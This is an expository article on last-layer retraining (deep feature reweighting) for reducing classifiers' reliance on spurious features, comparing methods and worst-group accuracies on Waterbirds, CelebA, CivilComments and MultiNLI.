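# Last-layer retraining on small group-balanced sets to reduce reliance on spurious correlations

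## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

Last-layer retraining is a way to repair a neural-network classifier that relies on *spurious features*, which predict the right answer in the training data but have no bearing on it. An engineer trains the network in the ordinary way, then refits only its final linear layer on a small, separate set of examples. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites the case of networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

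The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset with 4,795 training images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other species). In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in front of a forest. The rest have the opposite background.

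Each image $x$ has a *label* $y$ (the kind of bird) and a spurious feature $s$ (the background). The *core feature* is whatever determines the label in every image, here the bird itself. A *group* is the set of examples with the same pair $(y, s)$, so Waterbirds has four groups. The two *minority groups*, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, break the usual association and together contain 240 of the training images. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly and get every minority image wrong.

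Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and researchers report *worst-group accuracy* beside it, the lowest test accuracy over all groups:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \Pr\bigl[f(x)=y \,\bigm|\, (x,y)\in g\bigr].$$

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinarily trained network on Waterbirds correctly classifies 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy is thus 72.6%. To compute *mean accuracy* on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training data, because the test set has a different mix of groups. With those weights (roughly 73%, 22%, 4% and 1%, in the same order), the network's mean accuracy is 97.3%, compared with 85.4% if the groups were weighted equally.

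Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), seeks the network $f$ with the smallest average loss, $\frac1n\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. This formula does not account for groups, and minority images supply only one term in twenty. Even so, a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence classified every training group perfectly, but its test accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how this can happen with a toy linear problem that has one spurious feature, one core feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. ERM separates the majority examples by the spurious feature and memorises the minority examples using the noise features, which does not help it classify new minority examples.

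### Backbone and final layer

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, write a classifier as a composition $h \circ e$. The *backbone* $e$, which is everything before the final layer, turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $z = e(x)$. In ResNet-50, the image network most common in this work, $z$ has 2,048 entries. The final linear layer $h$ only takes weighted sums of these entries. With two labels, it reduces to a single score, $w^\top z + b$, whose sign determines the predicted label.

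To refit the final layer, one discards the old $w$ and $b$, runs each example of a *reweighting set* through the backbone once, stores the feature vectors, and fits new weights to them. With the backbone frozen, this is plain logistic regression. For $m$ examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ it minimises

$$L(w,b)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\,(w^\top z_i+b)}\Bigr)+\lambda R(w).$$

The first term shrinks as the scores move further to the correct side of zero. The second is an optional penalty on large weights, such as the sum of their absolute values, with strength $\lambda$. For three or more labels, each label $k$ gets its own $w_k$ and $b_k$, and the loss on an example becomes $-\log\bigl(e^{w_y^\top z+b_y}/\sum_k e^{w_k^\top z+b_k}\bigr)$. With the usual penalties the problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima, which can complicate training a whole network. Once the features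 were stored, Kirichenko and colleagues could fit a final layer to 1.2 million images in minutes on one GPU.

A made-up example with two features shows how refitting the last layer can change a prediction. Let $z_1$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let $z_2$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. With weights $(1, 3)$, a waterbird on land scores $1-3=-2$ and is misclassified as a landbird. With weights $(3, 1)$, the same stored vector scores $+2$ and is classified correctly. But if the backbone produced nothing like $z_1$, no choice of weights would help. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how closely real backbones match the two-feature example.

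The reweighting set also matters, because if it were as skewed as the training set, a heavy weight on the background would again lower the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues use a *group-balanced* set, which has the same number of examples from each group, and call the method deep feature reweighting (DFR). A *class-balanced* set has the same number of examples of each label, regardless of group. Last-layer retraining (LLR) is the broader term and implies no particular balance, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Researchers also fit linear classifiers to frozen features just to find out what the features contain, and such a classifier is called a *linear probe*.

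### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to say whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to say whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity such as a religion or a race. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether the second sentence of a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody", "nothing") in the second sentence. Experimenters rarely train from scratch and usually start with a ResNet-50 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection for images, or the language model BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia, for text.

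The group sizes below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The last column shows how strongly the spurious feature predicts the label. For example, 98.4% of training images with a land background show landbirds.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Training | Validation | Share of label, given the feature (training) |
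|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 467 | 98.4% |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 466 | 14.8% |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 133 | 1.6% |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 133 | 85.2% |
| CelebA | not blond | female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 75.8% |
| | not blond | male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 98.0% |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 24.2% |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 182 | 2.0% |
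| CivilComments (four groups) | not toxic | no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 92.1% |
| | not toxic | identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 83.6% |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 7.9% |
| | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 16.4% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 30.0% |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 76.1% |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 35.2% |
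| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 613 | 10.4% |
| | neither | no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 34.8% |
| | neither | negation | 1,992 | 797 | 13.6% |

Kirichenko et al. and Idrissi et al. list the same four group sizes as the Waterbirds rows here, but assign them differently, making waterbirds on water the largest group and landbirds on water the smallest. Sagawa et al., who built the dataset, confirm that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.

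The four datasets pose different problems. In Waterbirds, the background nearly determines the label. In MultiNLI, only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a network cannot reach high accuracy from that feature alone. In CivilComments, most comments that mention an identity are harmless, and the imbalance between labels (89% to 11%) is more striking than the link between label and identity.

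The worst group is not always the smallest. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network on MultiNLI had its lowest accuracy, 67.9%, on "neither" pairs with a negation. The next lowest, 77.0%, was on contradictions without a negation, a group with 57,498 training examples. Accuracy on the smallest group, entailments with a negation, was 80.4%. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues identify the worst group as toxic comments that mention an identity, even though these comments fit the usual association between identity mentions and toxicity. A rare label can evidently hurt a group's accuracy as much as a misleading feature does.

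Within each label, the Waterbirds validation set has about as many land backgrounds as water backgrounds (467 and 466 for landbirds, 133 each for waterbirds), whereas the training set is heavily skewed. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split so that they could reliably measure accuracy on the rare groups and tune competing methods. They warn that in a typical application the validation set would be a random sample of the skewed data. The unusual split affects many later results, and its effect on last-layer retraining is large because researchers usually take the reweighting set from the validation data. The Waterbirds validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set, yet it contains 599 minority images against the training set's 240. Refitting on it therefore uses much better balanced data, even without group labels. The other three benchmarks don't have this advantage. In CelebA,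 for instance, blond men make up about 0.9% of both the training and validation sets.

CivilComments exists in two versions. Both use the training, validation and test split from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data. The version in the table merges eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religion) into a single yes-or-no feature, which gives four groups. The original WILDS protocol, which *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes step by step, keeps the identities separate, pairs each with both labels, and takes the lowest accuracy over the resulting 16 groups. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, because accuracy over all comments that mention any identity can hide a bad result on one of them. Kirichenko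 and colleagues report 70.1% for DFR on 16 groups, while LaBonte and colleagues, with their own implementation, report 81.8% on four. LaBonte and colleagues also list the original DFR paper among the users of the four-group version, although that paper describes the 16-group protocol.

### The main alternatives

Three other methods are the usual baselines, and they differ in the group labels they need. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group, $\max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. It keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of those with high loss, so it needs a group label on every training example. It also needs strong regularization to limit how closely the network fits its training data. Without it, Group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as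 ERM, but with a strong penalty on the network's weights it scored 86.7%. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, needs no group labels on the training data. It trains a first network briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the first network's training errors many times. The errors serve as a rough stand-in for the minority groups. On Waterbirds they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although these made up only 19.1% of the errors. The simplest method, training on a group-balanced subset, discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains the whole network as usual. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes this subsampling formally. It also requires a group label on every training example, and on Waterbirds it leaves 224 of 4,795 images.

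Kirichenko and colleagues collected the following worst-group accuracies, with CivilComments in its 16-group version.

| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | no | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | no | yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group-balanced subset | yes | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
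| Group DRO | yes | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

All three alternatives use group labels in the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training, and much of their success depends on those labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues ran the same comparison on all four benchmarks and found that worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for the group-balanced subset, 14.9 for Group DRO and 19.7 for JTT.

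ERM also benefits from tuning for worst-group accuracy, so its baseline results vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for ERM, picked the best by worst-group validation accuracy, and reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence with standard settings and got 60.0% and 41.1%. A 20-point gain over ERM can therefore mean quite different things in two papers, depending on how well ERM was tuned in each.

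## The view that only the final layer is at fault

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the backbone of an ordinarily trained network already represents the core features well, and that the fault lies in how the final layer weights them. On this view, a network that labels a duck in a forest as a landbird has learned what distinguishes ducks but gives the forest more weight. Refitting the final layer on group-balanced data should then be enough. They limit this claim to the popular benchmarks and grant that better training could still improve the features.

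### Removing the background

To tell the two explanations apart, Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each of four versions of the Waterbirds training set. In the first, 95% of the birds have their usual background, as in the standard dataset. In the second, all of them do, because the experimenters removed both minority groups. In the third, half do, and the fourth shows every bird cut out on plain grey. They tested every network on normal images and on grey cut-outs. The groups of cut-outs differ only in the bird, so worst-group accuracy on them is the accuracy on the harder of the two labels.

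| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey cut-outs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the usual background | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey cut-outs | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained at 95% gains 20 points when the background is removed, and comes within two points of the network trained on cut-outs. The network trained at 100% never saw a bird on a mismatched background and could have fitted its whole training set from the backgrounds alone. Its worst-group accuracy is below 50% on normal images but reaches 94% on cut-outs, so its failure on normal images can't come from an inability to tell the birds apart.

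The network in the last row was trained on cut-outs, so it could not learn from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy on normal images is still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the 95% network. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy as much as a misleading association does. The balanced network gives a better estimate of how much backgrounds lower the accuracy of a network that has trained on them, about three points. Most of the 20-point gap at 95% therefore seems to come from conflict between bird and background.

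Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. When the two matched in 95% of training images, the network's worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on normal images and 93.1% on landscapes without a bird. When they matched in 100%, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. These results nearly mirror those of the first experiment, so a built-in preference for scenery doesn't explain the problem. The networks all started from ImageNet weights, which already carry information about birds and landscapes, but the researchers found similar behaviour in small networks trained from scratch on synthetic images.

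### Bird and background scores roughly add

A second observation concerns the *logits*, the raw scores that the final layer computes for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on Waterbirds and computed its logits for each test image, for the bird alone and for the background alone. The first was close to the sum of the other two:

$$\text{logit}(\text{bird on background})\approx\text{logit}(\text{bird alone})+\text{logit}(\text{background alone}).$$

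They call this *logit additivity* and take it as a sign that the network processes foreground and background almost independently and combines them only at the end. They show the fit in scatter plots but do not quantify it. The logits for birds alone followed those for the full images more closely than the logits for backgrounds alone did.

Additivity would explain the background-removal results. In the earlier example with weights $(1, 3)$, the misclassified waterbird on land scored $-2$. A grey background contributes nothing, so the same bird on grey scores $1$ and is classified correctly.

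However, neither observation proves that a new final layer could repair the network. Suppose the backbone had only one output, $z = \text{bird} + 3\times\text{background}$, with each term equal to $\pm1$. This network would produce both observations, since its scores add exactly and it would classify every cut-out correctly. But waterbirds would have $z=4$ on water and $z=-2$ on land, and landbirds $z=2$ on water and $z=-4$ on land, so no threshold on $z$ would separate the two kinds of bird. With 2,048 features, such complete mixing is unlikely, but partial mixing is possible. The direct test is to refit the final layer and measure the result.

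### Why the spurious feature gets the larger weight

Even with cleanly separated features, ordinary training can have good reason to favour the spurious one. Take two labels, $y=\pm1$, that are equally common, and two binary features. The core feature $c$ agrees with the label 90% of the time and the spurious feature $s$ agrees with it 95% of the time, independently of each other once the label is fixed. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label are

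$$\ln\frac{\Pr(y=1\mid c,s)}{\Pr(y=-1\mid c,s)}=c\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=c\ln 9+s\ln 19\approx 2.20\,c+2.94\,s.$$

Logistic regression models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, so with enough data and no penalty it finds exactly these weights. Whenever $c$ and $s$ disagree, the score takes the sign of $s$, because the weight on $s$ (2.94) exceeds the weight on $c$ (2.20). The classifier therefore gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

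This policy maximizes average accuracy. When the two features disagree in the training data, the spurious one is right in 19 of 28 cases (68%). Following it everywhere gives a mean accuracy of 95%.

When the weights are refit on group-balanced data with the features unchanged, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, so its weight is $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$. The core feature keeps its weight of 2.20, since its accuracy within each group has not changed. Accuracy is now 90% in every group, and the mean on the original training mix falls from 95% to 90%. The refit model no longer uses a feature that was useful on that mix, so some loss in mean accuracy is expected even when the method works perfectly.

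The refitting data need not be exactly balanced. If minority examples make up a fraction $m$ of them, the spurious feature gets the weight $\ln\frac{1-m}{m}$, and the core feature outweighs it as soon as

$$\ln\frac{1-m}{m}<\ln 9,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m>10\%.$$

| Minority share of refitting data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
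| 5% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 100% | 0% |
| 9% | 2.20 | 2.31 | 100% | 0% |
| 11% | 2.20 | 2.09 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The threshold is 10% because the core feature is wrong 10% of the time. A more accurate core feature needs less balance, and the classifier would rely on one that was right 97% of the time even at the training data's 5% minority share. Real features vary in strength, so a clear duck can outweigh an indistinct shoreline, and the classifier's predictions shift gradually as the balance changes. This is presumably why ordinary training gets about three quarters of the worst group right on Waterbirds, while the toy classifier gets none.

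### The DFR algorithm

Deep feature reweighting, introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, applies this idea using a held-out reweighting set, normally the validation data.

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way, with no group labels. They used 100 epochs (passes through the data) for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 5 for the two text datasets, without early stopping.
2. Freeze the backbone, run the held-out examples through it and store their feature vectors.
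3. Standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the reweighting data. The same shift and scale then apply to the test features.
4. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. This leaves $4\times133=532$ images for Waterbirds and $4\times182=728$ for CelebA.
5. Fit a new logistic regression from scratch with an L1 penalty, $R(w)=\sum_j|w_j|$.
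6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with fresh random draws until there are ten fits, and average their weights.

The L1 penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, which removes irrelevant features. This matters when there are only 532 images to fit 2,048 weights. Averaging ten models uses more images from the larger groups while keeping the groups balanced in each fit. Because the models are linear, averaging their weights gives a single linear classifier whose score is the average of their ten scores.

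The penalty strength is the only setting to tune in the second stage. The researchers fit on one half of the validation data, choose among seven strengths by worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on both halves. The groups in CivilComments overlap, so the researchers assign each comment to the smallest group that contains it before balancing that dataset.

### Results on the four benchmarks

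Kirichenko and colleagues report the following accuracies. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy. The CivilComments results use the 16-group version, and the DFR figures are averages over five runs.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training (ERM) | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
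| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

DFR raises worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points on Waterbirds, 41.4 on CelebA, 8.8 on MultiNLI and 14.5 on CivilComments. Mean accuracy falls by 3.9, 4.0, 0.7 and 4.9 points respectively. The two-feature example predicts such losses, and Group DRO has them too. The two methods' worst-group accuracies are within a point of each other on CelebA and CivilComments, a gap smaller than the spread between DFR's runs on CelebA. DFR leads by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, and Group DRO leads by 3 on MultiNLI.

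The methods use different data, though. Unlike Group DRO, DFR needs no group labels in the training set, but it fits its final layer to the validation set instead of using that set only for tuning. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) is a closer match because it has the same labels as DFR. It uses the labelled validation set to infer groups for the training data, then trains a robust network on the result. Its worst-group accuracy is lower than DFR's on Waterbirds (89.0%), higher on CelebA (89.8%) and MultiNLI (76.6%), and about equal on CivilComments (69.9%). DFR is therefore not clearly more accurate than SSA, but it retrains only the final layer, with a logistic regression, whereas SSA needs to train further networks.

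In the first of two more direct tests of whether the fault is in the final layer, the researchers varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and data augmentation used to train the original Waterbirds network. Across eight configurations, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The configuration that started at 24.1% rose to 88.0%. On this dataset, a low worst-group accuracy before DFR is therefore only weak evidence that the network's features are poor.

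The second experiment asked whether it helps to refit more of the network. Starting the chosen layers from scratch and training them on balanced validation data gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Layers refitted | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The collapse in the bottom row is little evidence of where the fault lies, because a few hundred images would not be expected to be enough to train a ResNet-50 from scratch. For a fairer comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned the whole network on the balanced validation images, without using the skewed training set. This gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. DFR beats both figures by almost four points, which suggests that its backbone learned something useful from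 the skewed data. But fine-tuning on balanced data, with no special treatment of the final layer, also did far better on Waterbirds than ordinary training, which reached 74.9%.

### Held-out data against reused training data

The argument so far assumes that the minority examples used for refitting have features similar to those of minority examples at test time. This holds for held-out examples but can fail for examples the backbone was trained on. An overfitted backbone may have memorised a training image of a waterbird in a forest, and may then produce features that clearly mark it as a waterbird. Fitting the final layer to such features does little to reduce the weight on the background. New images of waterbirds in forests will not produce the memorised features, so the classifier will misclassify them.

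Kirichenko and colleagues tested this view by refitting the final layer on a balanced subset of the training data. In a variant, they trained the backbone on data without the minority groups, then used those unseen examples in the refit. They measured worst-group accuracy in both cases.

| Backbone trained on | Final layer fitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
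| Full training set | Balanced validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Full training set | Balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training set without minorities | Balanced training data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Training set without minorities | No refit | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% | 8.4% |

Refitting on held-out data works better than refitting on training data on all four benchmarks, even though the researchers also tuned the relative weight of the labels for the training data. The Waterbirds comparison is the least clean, because the validation set has 133 images of the smallest group and the training set has only 56. On CelebA, a balanced subset of the training data has 1,387 images per group, against 182 for the validation data, but the validation data still do better by 7.6 points. Using fresh examples evidently helped more there than having over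 seven times as many.

The third row isolates the effect better, since the refit uses the same minority examples as in the second row and only the backbone's exposure to them differs. CelebA rises from 80.7% to 89.0% and CivilComments from 58.0% to 66.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues write that this variant beats the refit on reused data on every dataset, but on Waterbirds it scores 89.9% against 90.2%, so it does no better there. To check the explanation, they projected the Waterbirds features onto two dimensions. The minority groups in the reweighting set and the test set overlapped when the backbone had not trained on the reweighting set's minority examples, and separated when it had.

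This variant is also the strongest evidence for the view as a whole. With minority groups removed, the Waterbirds backbone trained only on images whose background matched the bird. In CivilComments, the remaining toxic comments all mentioned an identity and the remaining harmless ones never did, so the classifier got only 8.4% of its worst group right. Refitting the final layer raised this to 66.5%. CelebA is an easier test, because removing blond men leaves both blond and dark-haired women, and a network still has to learn hair colour to tell them apart. The variant is less practical than standard DFR, because choosing which examples to withhold requires group labels for the whole training set.

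Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found an even larger benefit from fresh data. They trained a backbone on 70% of the training set, then used Group DRO to fit one final layer to the other 30% and another to the data the backbone had already seen. Worst-group accuracy was higher with the fresh data, at 89.6% against 75.2% on Waterbirds, 90.6% against 69.2% on CelebA and 77.9% against 67.9% on MultiNLI, though only 68.6% against 67.6% on CivilComments. Their explanation is that memorised examples already have a low loss, so their gradients carry little information. This should hurt Group DRO in particular, because it works by finding groups with a high loss. It may also be why the gap on Waterbirds is 14 points in their experiment but under 3 in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment.

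### Earlier and concurrent versions of the idea

Researchers had refitted classifiers on frozen features before 2022. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) did so in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, for datasets in which some labels are much rarer than others. One benchmark, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 labels with 5 to 1,280 training images each. They trained a network normally for 90 epochs, froze the backbone, reset the final layer and trained it for another 10 epochs on the same images, drawing every label equally often. With a ResNeXt-50 network, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 44.4% to 49.5%. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% for labels with fewer than 20 training images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% for labels with more than 100.

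Their other findings are consistent with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. Ordinary sampling produced better features than any of the balanced schemes they tried. Fine-tuning the backbone together with the classifier gave 46.3%, or 48.8% with a smaller learning rate, both below the result with frozen features. They also found that the final layer's weight vectors were longer for common labels than for rare ones, which gives common labels a larger share of the feature space. Shrinking the long vectors by replacing $w_k$ with $w_k/\lVert w_k\rVert^{\tau}$, for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1, reached 49.4% without any retraining.

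Rescaling a label's whole weight vector $w_k$ can correct for a rare label but not for a spurious feature such as the background, because it doesn't change the ratio of bird weights to background weights. Class-balanced retraining can change that ratio, but balancing the labels doesn't remove the association between label and background. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with both methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, using a version of rescaling that learns one factor per label. They also included two intermediate methods that draw every group equally often.

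| Method | Data for the refit | Balancing | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rescaling (Kang and colleagues) | Training | Equal draws per label | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Classifier retraining (Kang and colleagues) | Training | Equal draws per label | 74.5% | 52.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Training | Equal draws per group | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | Equal draws per group | 89.2% | 67.7% |
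| DFR on reused data | Training | Subsampling by group | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| DFR | Validation | Subsampling by group | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Drawing groups equally often repeats the same few minority examples, whereas subsampling discards majority examples until the groups are the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that subsampling is essential. The table doesn't quite establish this, since the DFR rows also differ from the others in their L1 penalty, their averaging over ten fits and their optimizer. Nguyen and colleagues compared subsampling with weighting the groups on identical features. Subsampling was slightly better on CelebA and CivilComments but worse on Waterbirds (81.1% against 87.1%) and MultiNLI. Their Waterbirds subsample must have been tiny, though, because 30% of the 56 waterbirds on land is about 17 images.

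Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, came closer to DFR because they studied minority groups rather than rare labels. They asked whether the bias of an ordinarily trained network sits in its representation or in its classification layer. Plots of the learned features showed the groups in reasonably distinct clusters, which suggested that the bias was in the classification layer. Menon and colleagues proposed two corrections. One freezes the features and refits the classifier after subsampling the dominant groups. The other keeps the old classifier and moves its decision threshold by an amount that depends on the spurious feature, so that a bird on land needs a lower score to count as a waterbird. The second correction requires knowing the background of every test image, which DFR does not. They found that with such corrections, larger networks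 could have better worst-group accuracy than smaller ones, contrary to the worry that extra capacity makes the problem worse.

According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the refit in that earlier work reused part of the training data, and DFR differs mainly in using held-out data. They also extended the experiments to text and to ImageNet classifiers' reliance on background and texture.

Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits (CROIS), by Nguyen and colleagues, appeared in the same month as DFR and is the method most similar to it. Like DFR, it fits the final layer to examples that the backbone has not seen, but it runs Group DRO on that layer alone instead of equalising group sizes. Nguyen and colleagues were less interested in what networks learn than in keeping Group DRO from overfitting small groups, as it does when it trains a whole network. Using half of the validation data for fitting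 and half for choosing the model, CROIS reached 90.9% on Waterbirds, 88.5% on CelebA, 77.4% on MultiNLI and 70.3% on CivilComments. It matches DFR on CelebA and CivilComments, trails it by 2 points on Waterbirds and beats it by almost 3 on MultiNLI, where DFR had lagged behind Group DRO. DFR's shortfall on MultiNLI therefore seems to come more from how it fits the final layer than from poor features, although the two papers trained their backbones separately.

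Nguyen and colleagues also applied Group DRO to the whole network, using the same 30% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 79.8% on Waterbirds, 78.3% on CelebA and 75.1% on MultiNLI, compared with 90.2%, 90.4% and 78.0% when only the final layer was trained. On CivilComments both versions scored 69.1%. Training the whole network therefore brought no gain on any of the four datasets. As with the experiment on refitting more layers, part of the difference may be due to how easily a large network overfits a small set.

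Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, independently reached a similar conclusion in domain generalization, where a network trains on data from several known sources, or domains, and has to perform well on an unseen one. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains, froze it and fitted a new linear classifier using extra images from the test domain. They call this "cheating" because the rules of the task forbid using that domain. The new classifier improved on the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 points and usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short.

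Rosenfeld and colleagues checked whether the refit linear classifier did well merely because it had enough features to fit almost anything. They fit the same kind of classifier to a pretrained network that they had not fine-tuned on the training domains. It did not perform well, so the useful features came from the fine-tuning. But they used the refit only as a diagnosis. Their proposed method, DARE, is for cases where no labelled data from the test domain is available. It rescales the features of each training domain to a common mean and covariance, fits one linear classifier to the result, and applies an approximate version of the same adjustment to new data. DFR instead assumes that someone can collect a small, group-balanced labelled set.

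## The view that better group balance explains the gains

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refit needs group-balanced data. They split a skewed training set at random, trained a network on 95% of it and refitted the final layer on the other 5%. They balanced the labels in both stages but used no group labels, not even to choose settings. The small part was as skewed as the large one, so the refit should have favoured the spurious feature much as the first stage did. Yet worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points over a network trained on all the data with balanced labels. They called this a "free lunch" because it required no extra data or labels, and they left the explanation to future work.

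### Class-balanced refitting

Class-balanced last-layer retraining is DFR without group labels. It samples each class equally often, instead of each group. LaBonte and colleagues otherwise used the same setup as in their own version of DFR, which trains the final layer in small batches with a fixed L2 penalty. In their main comparison, the held-out data are half of the validation set. The ordinarily trained network in the top row also received that half as extra training data.

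| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (four groups) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ordinary training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Refit without balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced refit | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| DFR (group-balanced refit) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On average across the four datasets, the class-balanced refit reaches 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, and the unbalanced refit reaches 76%. Class balancing does about as well as DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it falls 13 points short on CelebA and 6 points short on MultiNLI, where it is also worse than ordinary training.

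Group sizes explain most of this pattern. All examples in a group have the same label, so balancing the labels also changes how often each group appears. The shares below follow from the validation counts given earlier.

| Benchmark | Group | Share of held-out data | Share after class balancing | Share with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
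| CelebA | blond man | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| CivilComments | toxic, identity | 6.5% | 29.1% | 25.0% |
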